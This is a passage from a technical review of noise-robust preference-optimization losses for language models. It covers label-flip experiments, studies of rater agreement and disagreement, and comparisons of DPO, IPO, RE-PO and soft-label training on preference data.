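| UltraFeedback, Qwen 1.5B, one epoch | 30%, random | 37.8 → 26.4 | 0.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 1.5B, two epochs | 30%, random | 50.0 → 34.5 | 0.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B, one epoch | 10%, tied to features | 67.0 → 60.1 | 0.3 |
| Golden HH, Pythia 1B, one epoch | 10%, tied to features | 87.0 → 34.1 | 2.6 |

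The choice of opponent explains little of the range, because large differences remain after the conversion. The dataset and the kind of flip matter more. Golden HH pairs GPT-4's responses with much weaker ones, and Xu and colleagues suggest that such distinct sources encourage overfitting. After training on the flipped labels, the model wrote worse answers than it had before any preference training.

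Slowing training down can lose at most the improvement that training would have produced. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, before preference training, won just 21.6% of comparisons with its DPO-trained version, so slower training could have lost a large improvement. A short run that barely improves the model will look robust under any loss. The experiments also used different judges, GPT-4o-mini for the Llama tests and a reward model for the Qwen tests, and a less consistent judge pulls every win rate towards 50%.

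Some differences in flip-test scores are too small to be conclusive because the tests used few prompts. Cho and colleagues reported results on 80 prompts, where PLC-DPO scored 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The standard error is about 5.6 points, so the peak at 20% is probably noise. RE-PO's fall from 46.9% to 38.8% over the same range isn't conclusive either.

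The choice of comparison model can also reverse the apparent trend. Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO trained on the same flipped data, and on Nectar PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 50.0% with no flips to 72.3% with 30% of labels flipped. The win rate could rise without PLC-DPO improving, because DPO was getting worse.

### How far injected flips resemble real errors

Most of these experiments flip labels at random. Real raters are inconsistent mostly on close pairs, and they share biases tied to features such as length. Random flips are easier to detect than these errors because they often land on clear pairs, and easier to average out because they don't systematically favor any wrong preference.

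Some experiments make flipped labels even easier to detect by first removing pairs with close ratings. For its flip tests on UltraFeedback, the FA-DPO study dropped pairs whose ratings differed by 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. The 0% condition used the full set, so the difference between the 0% and 10% results reflects the removed pairs as well as the flips.

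The 0% column still contains the original raters' errors. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping a random 30% brings the total to 38%, because some flips correct existing errors. A method given 30% as the "true" flip rate is therefore using too low a figure. When a robust loss beats DPO at 0%, it may be correcting some of the original errors or just training faster, and experimenters can't tell which from their record of the flips. The test labels usually come from the same source. With a 20% error rate, a model that ranked every pair correctly would score only 80% on them, and a model that had learned the raters' shared biases could score higher.

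## What studies of rater disagreement show

A developer who wants to correct for rater error has to know how common it is. The best evidence comes from studies in which several people judged the same pair, or one person judged it twice. These studies measure agreement, and converting agreement into an error rate requires an assumption about why judgments differ.

### How often raters agree

In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and a rater's preferred response is the one they scored higher. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if its raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had significant preferences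 in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. A version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Smaller studies report how often two raters gave the same answer. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three PhD students label 300 Chinese-language pairs with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social skills, had three raters choose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%, so two raters picked at random from the three would agree 57% of the time. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, separated MultiPref's raters into crowdworkers and screened experts. Two of each labeled every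 pair, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the 10,461 pairs.

The studies gave raters different numbers of possible answers, so these figures don't show which raters were more careful. Random guessing gives 50% agreement with two labels and 25% with four, and a tie option gives raters another way to disagree.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to stored personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". This 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it is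 weak evidence for the expected pattern that stronger preferences are more stable. Some of the other 32% may not be reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a change.

### From agreement to an error rate

Papers on robust losses often cite low agreement as proof of a high flip rate. In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, which presents the ROPO loss, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared human raters, two language models and the original labels on a dataset of Reddit summaries. They used 200 pairs for the human raters and 1,000 for the models. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which they interpreted as 25% to 45% noise.

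That reading takes the rate of disagreement as the error rate. It would be correct if one side of each comparison never made a mistake. If both raters err, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, and a disagreement could be either rater's fault. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and two raters each miss it independently with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

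agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for the error rate gives

ε = ½ · [1 − √(2 · agreement − 1)]

Agreement of 76% then implies an error rate of 14%, and agreement of 57% implies 31%. By the same formula, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies an error rate of 20% per judgment.

The difference matters to a developer who puts the flip rate into a loss. rDPO, the unbiased correction, trains the model's probability for the observed label towards (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This target is about 180% at a flip rate of 31%, and 550% at 45%. Using the higher rate would push margins up much harder than the agreement data justify.

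Even the lower figures depend on the assumption that every pair has a right answer. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and make no mistakes, they agree 57% of the time when the true reward gap is about 0.8 on every pair, which means 69% of raters prefer the better response. They agree 76% of the time when the gap is about 1.8. Raters would also agree 76% of the time if they were unanimous on 52% of pairs and chose at random on the other 48% because those pairs were exact ties. None of the labels in these examples is a mistake, so the correct flip rate for a loss would be zero.

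The formula can also underestimate the error rate, because it assumes independent errors. If two raters both pick the longer answer whenever length and quality conflict, they will agree on all of those pairs and be wrong each time. Jin and colleagues found that six AI raters agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs, which would imply error rates of 2% to 6%. They agreed with one of the students on only 74% to 80% of pairs. The student may have been careless or wanted something else, or the AI raters may share tastes that people don't have. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

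The same caution applies when a reward model disagrees with a dataset's labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five public datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so this doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or involved nearly identical responses.

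### Do raters agree on the clearest pairs?

If raters disagree only because pairs are ambiguous, as Bradley-Terry assumes, agreement between two raters approaches 100% as the gap in quality grows. If each rater also makes slips, independently flipping the label at a constant rate ε, agreement levels off at (1 − ε)² + ε².

| True gap | Agreement, no flips | With 5% flips | With 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
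| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 59% | 57% |
| 2 | 79% | 73% | 69% |
| 3 | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 89% | 81% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 90% | 82% |

If two people judged the same hundred pairs, each with a score gap of 5, they would disagree on about one pair under plain Bradley-Terry and about eleven if 5% of labels were flipped. This is hard to test because it requires pairs known to be clear for some reason other than the labels themselves.

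Khorasani and colleagues tested rater agreement on HelpSteer3 by setting aside one rater's judgment, keeping the pair if the remaining raters all preferred the same response, and checking whether the held-out rater preferred it too. The held-out rater agreed in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the others' preference was weak, and in every case where it was moderate (1,864) or strong (2,065). Khorasani and colleagues warn that these rates apply only where the other raters agree, and do not show universal agreement.

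A simpler explanation for the two perfect scores is the dataset's own filter, which discards any pair whose three closest scores differ by more than two points. Khorasani and colleagues use a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, so a vote for the other response is at most −1, three points away from a 2. A pair with a dissenting vote could not have survived the filter if either of the other two raters gave a 2 or a 3, and at least one did in every case in the moderate and strong groups. Both scores would therefore be 100% whether or not raters make errors.

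The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had no such filter, and the repeat rate was only 73.9% even for "much better" pairs. Treating the 46 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 84%. If all these pairs were perfectly clear, that rate would mean a slip rate of 15%. But plain Bradley-Terry can produce the same numbers without slips if the true gap is 1.7 for the "much better" pairs and 0.9 for the "slightly better" ones. A strong preference on one day partly reflects that day's noise, so some pairs that a rater calls "much better" have only a modest true gap.

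Further evidence suggests that stated strength is a poor guide to how clear a pair is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref to learn the direction and strength of each preference. When they measured strength by how many of the four raters agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 points over a standard Bradley-Terry model. When they used the raters' own "slight" or "clear" ratings, it rose by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. They attribute the smaller gain partly to noise in self-reported strength and partly to the two categories allowing few usable rankings.

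Another approach uses the difference in quality between the models that wrote the responses, since pairs should tend to be clearer when one model is much better than the other. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared six systems that write long research answers, several of them close in quality. Agreement between raters rose substantially when the analysis kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system. Jha found no such pattern in MultiPref. The crowdworkers' majority label differed from the experts' on 48.1% of pairs between closely matched models, 50.3% of pairs in the middle group and 51.4% of those between widely separated models.

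The flat pattern is weaker evidence against plain Bradley-Terry than it first appears. A model's average quality is a poor predictor of which answer is better in a single pair, since the stronger model sometimes writes the worse one. Each pool also had only two raters, so a tie-breaking rule often decided its "majority". When Jha kept only the pairs on which each pool was unanimous, the two pools differed on just 23.6% of them, so the rule probably accounts for much of the 50%.

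Reward models offer an indirect check on whether raters disagree mainly where the gap between responses is small. If they do, the pairs that split raters should have the smallest reward margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this with several ordinary reward models, including two large public ones. A random pair on which raters diverged significantly had a smaller margin than a random other pair only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The comparison is harsh because the other pairs include ties, which should also have small margins. Still, this result and the pairs on which raters had significant preferences in opposite directions together suggest that a good deal of disagreement occurs where a single shared score would predict little.

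None of these studies shows whether agreement on truly clear pairs reaches 100%, or where it levels off if it doesn't. If it reaches 100%, the logistic loss has the right noise model, and a label that contradicts a well-founded margin should get nearly full weight. If agreement levels off because of slips, the exact likelihood fits best, and its flip rate can be calculated from the level of the plateau. Agreement of 90%, for example, implies a flip rate of about 5%. In that case, rDPO and the symmetric losses would also recover the right ranking, given enough labels.

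The need to correct for slips may also differ between datasets. HelpSteer3's filter removes the isolated dissenting votes that a slip on a clear pair would produce, but not errors that raters share. A developer who trains on its averaged labels therefore has less reason to correct for slips than one who trains on single judgments.

### Learning the link from comparisons

A second form of the clear-pair test doesn't need an outside measure of clarity. In the earlier example, where 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, plain Bradley-Terry predicts that 94% prefer A to C. If raters follow Bradley-Terry but 10% of labels are flipped, each 80% share would be 87.5% without the flips. Those shares imply that 98% prefer A to C, which the flips reduce to an observed 88%. Measuring the third comparison therefore gives some evidence about the link.

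*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) turns this idea into a method that estimates the link together with the scores. It starts with the logistic link and fits the scores. It then sorts the matchups by score gap and checks whether the observed win rates rise with the gap, as they should. Wherever they fall, it merges the neighbouring groups and replaces their win rates with the average, until the sequence never falls. Straight lines between the resulting points form the new link, and the method can then refit the scores and repeat. A constant flip rate would make the curve flatten out below 100%.

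Yamasaki first tested the method on simulated players whose results followed a Cauchy link, under which upsets remain fairly common even between very unequal opponents. The learned link predicted new results better than the logistic one in many settings. The advantage came from correcting the wrong link when data were plentiful, and mainly from the logistic model's overfitting when data were very scarce. Too many rounds of refitting also caused overfitting, so Yamasaki chose the number of rounds by cross-validation.

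In one season each of Premier League football and Major League Baseball, the learned link improved predictions only when a small share of the matchups was available for training. It helped across a wider range of training shares for 2,944 men's tennis matches among 457 players, and Yamasaki suggests that the logistic link may be wrong for the tennis data. All the real data came from sport, so the results are not direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

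Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies the same principle to language models. One method alternates between fitting a rising curve, as Yamasaki does, and training the model under that curve. Another estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar margins. A third compares pairs with other pairs to avoid estimating the curve, because a pair where raters preferred A should usually have a larger margin towards A than one where they preferred B.

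Kallus tested what happens when DPO's logistic link is wrong. The simulated raters had the link

½ · σ(4(d − s)) + ½ · σ(4(d + s))

where d is the true gap and s controls the departure from the logistic curve. This could describe two equally large groups, one biased towards the first response by s and the other biased towards the second by the same amount. At s = 1.5, a gap of 0.5 leaves raters split 51 to 49, and a gap of 3 makes them almost unanimous. With s = 0, where the link is logistic, DPO and the new methods all did well. As s grew, DPO's results got worse, while the method that averages similar pairs stayed the best throughout. A small experiment with a 600-million-parameter Qwen model and 5,000 prompts showed the same tendency for DPO, though Kallus advises reading it only qualitatively.

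Those experiments show that using the wrong link can be harmful, but their labels were simulated, so they don't show which link fits real raters. Public data make that hard to determine. Kallus's conditions for recovering the right model include prompts with at least three responses that have been compared with one another, as in the example with A, B and C. After Khorasani and colleagues removed ties from HelpSteer2's training data, 6,766 comparisons covered 6,765 prompts, so all but one prompt had only a single comparison.

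### Disagreement that reflects values

Something other than slips could cause agreement to plateau below 100%. If a tenth of raters sincerely want something different, two randomly chosen raters will agree only 82% of the time, even on a pair that everyone finds easy to judge. A 10% flip rate gives the same figure. Researchers can distinguish the two causes only by having the same people judge the same pairs again, because firm views persist while slips fall on different pairs each time.

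*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistent annotators were with themselves and with each other, but they were rating how similar two texts are, not which is better. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a reliability coefficient between 0.33 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect. This pattern suggests stable differences in how people judge. The preference studies don't provide a comparable pair of figures. The students in *TaP* agreed with each other more often than participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves, but the tasks were too different to combine the results.

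Zhang and colleagues read the prompts and responses of 100 diverging pairs in each dataset and developed a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the share of disagreements to which each cause contributed. A disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
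| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

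They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from annotation errors, but their analysis can't fully support the claim about errors. The last row refers to errors in the responses, which some raters miss or consider less serious, and the list has no category for a rater who clicked the wrong button. A slip like that doesn't change the responses, so someone reading the pair afterwards will usually find another plausible reason for the disagreement. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of why raters differed and did not ask them. The analysis does show that there are sensible reasons to prefer either response in most of these pairs.

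If raters sincerely disagree, calling the less common label an error removes a real view from the data. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, and the other lists some ways. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer the first response and 10% sincerely prefer the second. Under an exact likelihood with a 10% flip rate, the best fit treats all the dissent as slips and everyone as preferring the first response, so the best margin is infinite. A symmetric loss gives the same result for any majority. A method that estimates each rater's reliability will rate people who often side with the minority as less reliable, and then give their labels less weight on other questions too.

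Under the logistic loss, the best margin reflects how raters split, and is 2.2 for a 90% majority. But training to that margin doesn't make the model give the minority's preferred answer a tenth of the time, because at β = 0.05 a margin of 2.2 multiplies the odds between the two responses by e^44. So besides choosing a loss that reflects the size of the majority, the developer has to decide what the model should do when people want different things, for instance by asking the user or by training on vote shares.

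Preference datasets often leave out minority judgments, so the loss is never computed on them. The public release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual judgments to study them. Using AI raters can have a similar effect. On MultiPref pairs where human raters diverged and one response complied with a request while the other refused, an AI judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusing one 18%. A developer who replaced the human labels with the judge's would get labels that fairly consistently favor compliance, even though the human raters disagreed.

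It is harder to establish whether different groups of raters have different values. Jha kept only the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged the same answers, the corresponding figures for 246 comparisons were 30.5% and 8.5%.

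Experts and crowdworkers could have the same preferences and still show a reversal rate of 9.2%. Suppose that all four raters share one view of every pair and each independently records the opposite 20% of the time, with no ties. Both pools would then be unanimous on 46% of pairs, and on 11% of those they would choose opposite winners. Ambiguous pairs could also produce reversals, even if no rater made a mistake. Averages over many pairs would be better evidence of a systematic difference, because random disagreement mostly cancels. The two pools ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, and switching pools changed a model's win rate by at most 2.8 points.

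The six models may have kept the same order partly by luck. Jha estimates that switching pools had a 28% chance of changing the order, and that the chance would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range. The averages are less reassuring for preference training than for a leaderboard, because the loss uses each pair's label separately.

### Carelessness and unclear instructions

Some disagreement is not about values. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. The paper doesn't break this total down by reason, so 16% is not an estimate of carelessness, but the figure shows how much unreliable data a paid survey can contain before cleaning. Even after the removals, a third of the repeated choices changed within three days. Deeply held values rarely change that fast, so the likelier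 causes are weak preferences, slips and uncertainty about what the question meant.

How a question is asked affects the answers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs of items and by rating each item separately from 1 to 5. Their rankings were more alike when they compared pairs. In the separate ratings, 10% of one expert's scores were a 1 or a 5, compared with 81% of another's. Pairwise labels avoid this problem, but raters can still interpret the task differently, for example in deciding when to declare a tie. One expert never declared a tie, and another did so for a quarter of the pairs.

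Careful annotators can agree almost perfectly when the materials are clear and the question is narrow, with a definite answer. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an assistant should use what it remembers about a person, revised 112 unclear situations before two annotators judged them. The annotators then agreed on 99.25% of 400 decisions about whether a remembered preference applied. There is no agreement figure from before the revision, so the gain from clearer wording is unknown. Whether a preference applies is also less a matter of taste than which answer is better.

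Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, went further for general preference data by giving annotators a separate guideline for each pair, explaining what a good answer to that prompt would need. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have code run before judging whether it was correct. Liu and colleagues then used these labels to guide AI raters over a much larger collection. The resulting reward models did very well on seven benchmarks, and removing parts of the annotation procedure made them worse. This supports the view that better instructions improve labels, though Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the reward model, not agreement between raters. A detailed guideline can also produce agreement by settling in advance a question on which people would otherwise differ, such as how long an answer should be.

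The clearest evidence of error comes from AI raters, because researchers can repeat a question and change only an irrelevant detail. Jha had three open models judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders. Swapping the two responses reversed their choices on 45%, 25% and 24% of pairs. Changing only the required answer format was just as disruptive for one model, whose two sets of answers matched on only 47% of 500 pairs. Its choice moved from the first response to the second on 146 pairs and the other way on 3. Neither values nor ambiguity can explain such a lopsided shift. A developer can detect the order effect by showing each pair in both orders, but one who always uses the same answer format will see consistent labels and no sign of the format effect.

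## How the losses compare on ordinary preference data

Developers train on preference data that contains an unknown number of errors. To compare losses on such data, researchers train the same model with each loss and have a judge decide which version answers better. No loss performs best in every comparison, and a loss can perform best for reasons that have little to do with raters.

### IPO against DPO

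In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) found a clear advantage for IPO's squared loss over DPO's logistic loss. They used each loss, with three values of β, to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then compared the summaries with those of the starting model. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first, but the logistic model peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss model kept its gains.

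Agarwal and colleagues credit the curvature of the squared loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as a margin moves away from its best value. They prove a bound on how far the trained model can be from the ideal model for its loss, and the bound loosens as curvature falls. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while the logistic loss had a curvature of only 0.00066 at the average margin after training, about 7.3. Raising a margin from 7.3 to 8.3 lowers the logistic loss by only 0.0004, so the labels hardly constrain margins of that size.

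However, the low curvature arises partly because each pair has only one label, which affects the logistic loss like a unanimous vote and lets margins reach 7.3. If 80% of raters prefer one response and the loss includes all their votes, the best logistic margin is 1.4, where the curvature is still 0.16. The squared loss has a fixed target margin regardless of how the raters split. Its advantage here is therefore mostly that it stops margins from growing past the target, and stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would probably have made the gap much smaller. The theorem also measures each loss against its own ideal model, so it doesn't show which ideal is better. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the squared loss implies a less realistic model of raters than Bradley-Terry.

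Other comparisons disagree about which loss is better. Many use AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Kim and colleagues list results from earlier work in which IPO scores lower than DPO on this measure, while Cao and colleagues found that IPO scored higher. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared the two losses on Google's small PaLM 2-XS model, using the larger PaLM 2-L as both judge and opponent.

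| Model and test | DPO win rate | IPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (Kim and colleagues) | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (Cao and colleagues) | 40.8 | 43.6 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (Cao and colleagues) | 28.5 | 30.8 |
| PaLM 2-XS, helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 91.1 |
| PaLM 2-XS, harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 80.4 |
| PaLM 2-XS, plans for everyday tasks | 83.2 | 56.2 |

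The largest gap is on the planning data, where DPO leads by 27 points. On a version of that dataset without the most confident labels, IPO won 47.6% of comparisons, and the model before preference training won 47.7%. IPO apparently hardly improved the model, which suggests a badly chosen target or training strength more than a wrong assumption about raters.

### Bregman preference optimization

The scaled Basu loss of Kim and colleagues beat DPO in every comparison they report, even though it gives strongly contradicted pairs far more weight than DPO does. If such pairs were mostly mistakes, it should have done badly.

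| Test | Baseline | With scaled Basu loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B, against raters' preferred responses | 48.5 (DPO) | 57.0 |
| Summaries, GPT-J, against raters' preferred responses | 47.0 (DPO) | 61.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B, length-controlled | 15.1 (DPO) | 19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | 53.7 (SimPO) | 55.9 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, needs no reference model, and requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a set margin. The dialogue and summary tests used only 100 prompts each, and GPT-4 judged every pair of responses in both orders. Each of those win rates has a standard error of roughly 3.5 to 5 points, so the 8.5-point lead in dialogue could be due to chance.

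In dialogue, win rates rose with the parameter λ up to a point. Kim and colleagues intend a larger λ to favour confident pairs, but a proper loss with the logistic link cannot favour those pairs alone. Compared with the logistic loss, such a loss must multiply the weight by the same factor at margins h and −h. At λ = 0.5, that factor is about 1.7 at margins 1 and −1, and about 100 at 4 and −4.

One possible explanation is that the dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, has few wrong labels on clear pairs. Hölder-DPO's estimate that 25% of the labels in the same dataset are flipped seems to contradict this, but both could be true if most of the labels it counts as flipped are on close pairs. Another possibility is that hardly any pair reached a margin near −4 in one pass over the data, so the loss mainly acted as DPO with larger steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from the wider spread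 of margins at higher λ.

In the dialogue runs, the loss quickly raises the margins of agreeing pairs, but clipping stops it from pushing a pair's margin any higher once it passes 4.6, whereas DPO has no such cutoff.

The summarization result makes an explanation based on noise even less convincing. Like the Mistral and Llama runs, the summarization run used λ = −0.5, which gives weights close to DPO's for margins between −1 and 1. That setting performed about as well as DPO in dialogue but led it by 14 points on summaries. These gains therefore did not come from a large change in how the loss treats mildly contradicted labels.

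### RE-PO

RE-PO gives less weight to contradicted labels, depending on how reliable it estimates their source to be. Cao and colleagues added it to DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with each. CPO uses a logistic loss without a reference model, plus a term that raises the probability of the preferred response. RE-PO improved the length-controlled win rate in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and beat ordinary label smoothing in six.

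| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| rDPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

A reward model chose the preferred responses in these datasets, so the labels contain no careless human mistakes. RE-PO's gains may come from discounting the reward model's errors, or from faster growth in the margins, which also seemed to help the methods that discount contradicted pairs in the flip tests. For IPO, RE-PO also replaces the squared loss with a logistic one, so its gain of up to 4.7 points there is the combined effect of two changes.

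The seven-point gain depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues trained Mistral with eight combinations of the initial reliability and the speed at which RE-PO updates it. The combination they used in the main experiments had a win rate of 35.5%. The other seven beat DPO by 1.6 to 4.9 points, but two of them fell below DPO on the raw win rate, which isn't corrected for length.

RE-PO can estimate each rater's reliability separately on MultiPref, where it raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Cao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different judge and found similar gains. They compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate reliabilities work better than one shared by all raters. The gains are no larger overall than those on data with a single source of labels.

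### How a loss uses a vote share

When several raters judge the same pair, a developer can train on the share s who chose A, called a soft label, instead of the majority's choice. The loss for the pair becomes

s · ℓ(h) + (1 − s) · ℓ(−h)

When a share s of raters prefer response A, the expected value of a strictly proper loss is lowest when the margin h implies a probability of exactly s. If three of four raters prefer A, the gradient weight under the logistic loss is 0.75 − σ(h), which reaches zero at h = log 3, or about 1.1. The Brier score has the same target because it has the same link. The exponential loss e^(−h) has a target of about 0.55, and IPO's target is half what it would be if all raters agreed. Under a symmetric loss, the target doesn't depend on the size of the majority, and training pushes the margin as far as it can go.

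Listing the pair four times, with three labels for A and one for B, gives the same average loss as listing it once with a soft label of 0.75 for A. The existing formula therefore works for soft labels, provided the dataset keeps the individual votes.

Four votes are still a small sample. Raters who choose at random split three to one half the time, so one such split is weak evidence about the wider population. Because the loss is linear in s, these errors average out over similar pairs, but a flexible model may learn each pair's share separately. A unanimous vote also still has an infinite target. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary vote to each side, which lowers the target from 1.1 to 0.7 for a three-to-one split and from infinity to 1.6 for a unanimous vote.

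A vote share also does not correct for accidentally flipped labels. If 10% of labels are flipped and 75% of the recorded votes favour A, then 81% of annotators actually prefer A, and the correct target for the log-odds is 1.5.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with the logistic loss on either real raters' vote shares or majority labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, where one response is usually better by design, and PPE-P, which records people's choices between chatbot answers. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

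| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

With both datasets, models trained on vote shares gave better probabilities for people's everyday choices than models trained on majority labels. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels was so overconfident that it did worse on these choices than predicting 50% every time. Results on RewardBench were mixed, perhaps because a model that predicts disagreement is penalised on pairs with a clear answer.

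Fang and colleagues also used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small language model by reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with a larger reward model. Training against the majority-label reward model soon made the answers worse, as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. This was less of a problem with the vote-share model. Its rewards may be more accurate, but vote shares also produce smaller reward margins, which change the language model less during training unless the developer rescales the rewards.

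### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the share differently. In place of the probability of the preferred response, π(A), it puts the weighted geometric average π(A)^s · π(B)^(1−s), and it swaps the exponents for the rejected response. In DPO's margin the two averages partly cancel, which leaves

ℓ(h) = −log σ((2s − 1)h)

An even split has no effect on training, and a unanimous vote gives ordinary DPO. For anything between, the loss is not proper. It has no finite best margin, so the share affects how fast the model learns from a pair but not where it should stop. The gradient weights for a three-to-one vote show the difference:

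| Loss | h = −4 | h = 0 | h = 1.1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the majority label | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Logistic loss on the vote share | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23, downwards |
| Geometric averaging | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The improper loss nevertheless produced better answers in the PaLM 2 experiments. These are win rates against PaLM 2-L's own responses:

| Dataset | DPO | Logistic loss on soft labels | Geometric averaging |
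|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plans, most confident labels removed | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Of the three losses, the logistic loss on soft labels predicted labels best on the planning task, averaged over three test sets, but training with it produced the worst plans. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. A model that fits the preference data accurately may still give its highest probability to a common but mediocre response, which it writes when it always picks the most likely next word.

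Weaker training is a simpler explanation. The soft target stops increasing a pair's margin at 1.1, which leaves the language model closer to the starting model, and the starting model won only 47.7% of comparisons on plans. A smaller β would let the language model move further before it reaches that margin. The choice of β also mattered for geometric averaging, which did best on plans at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

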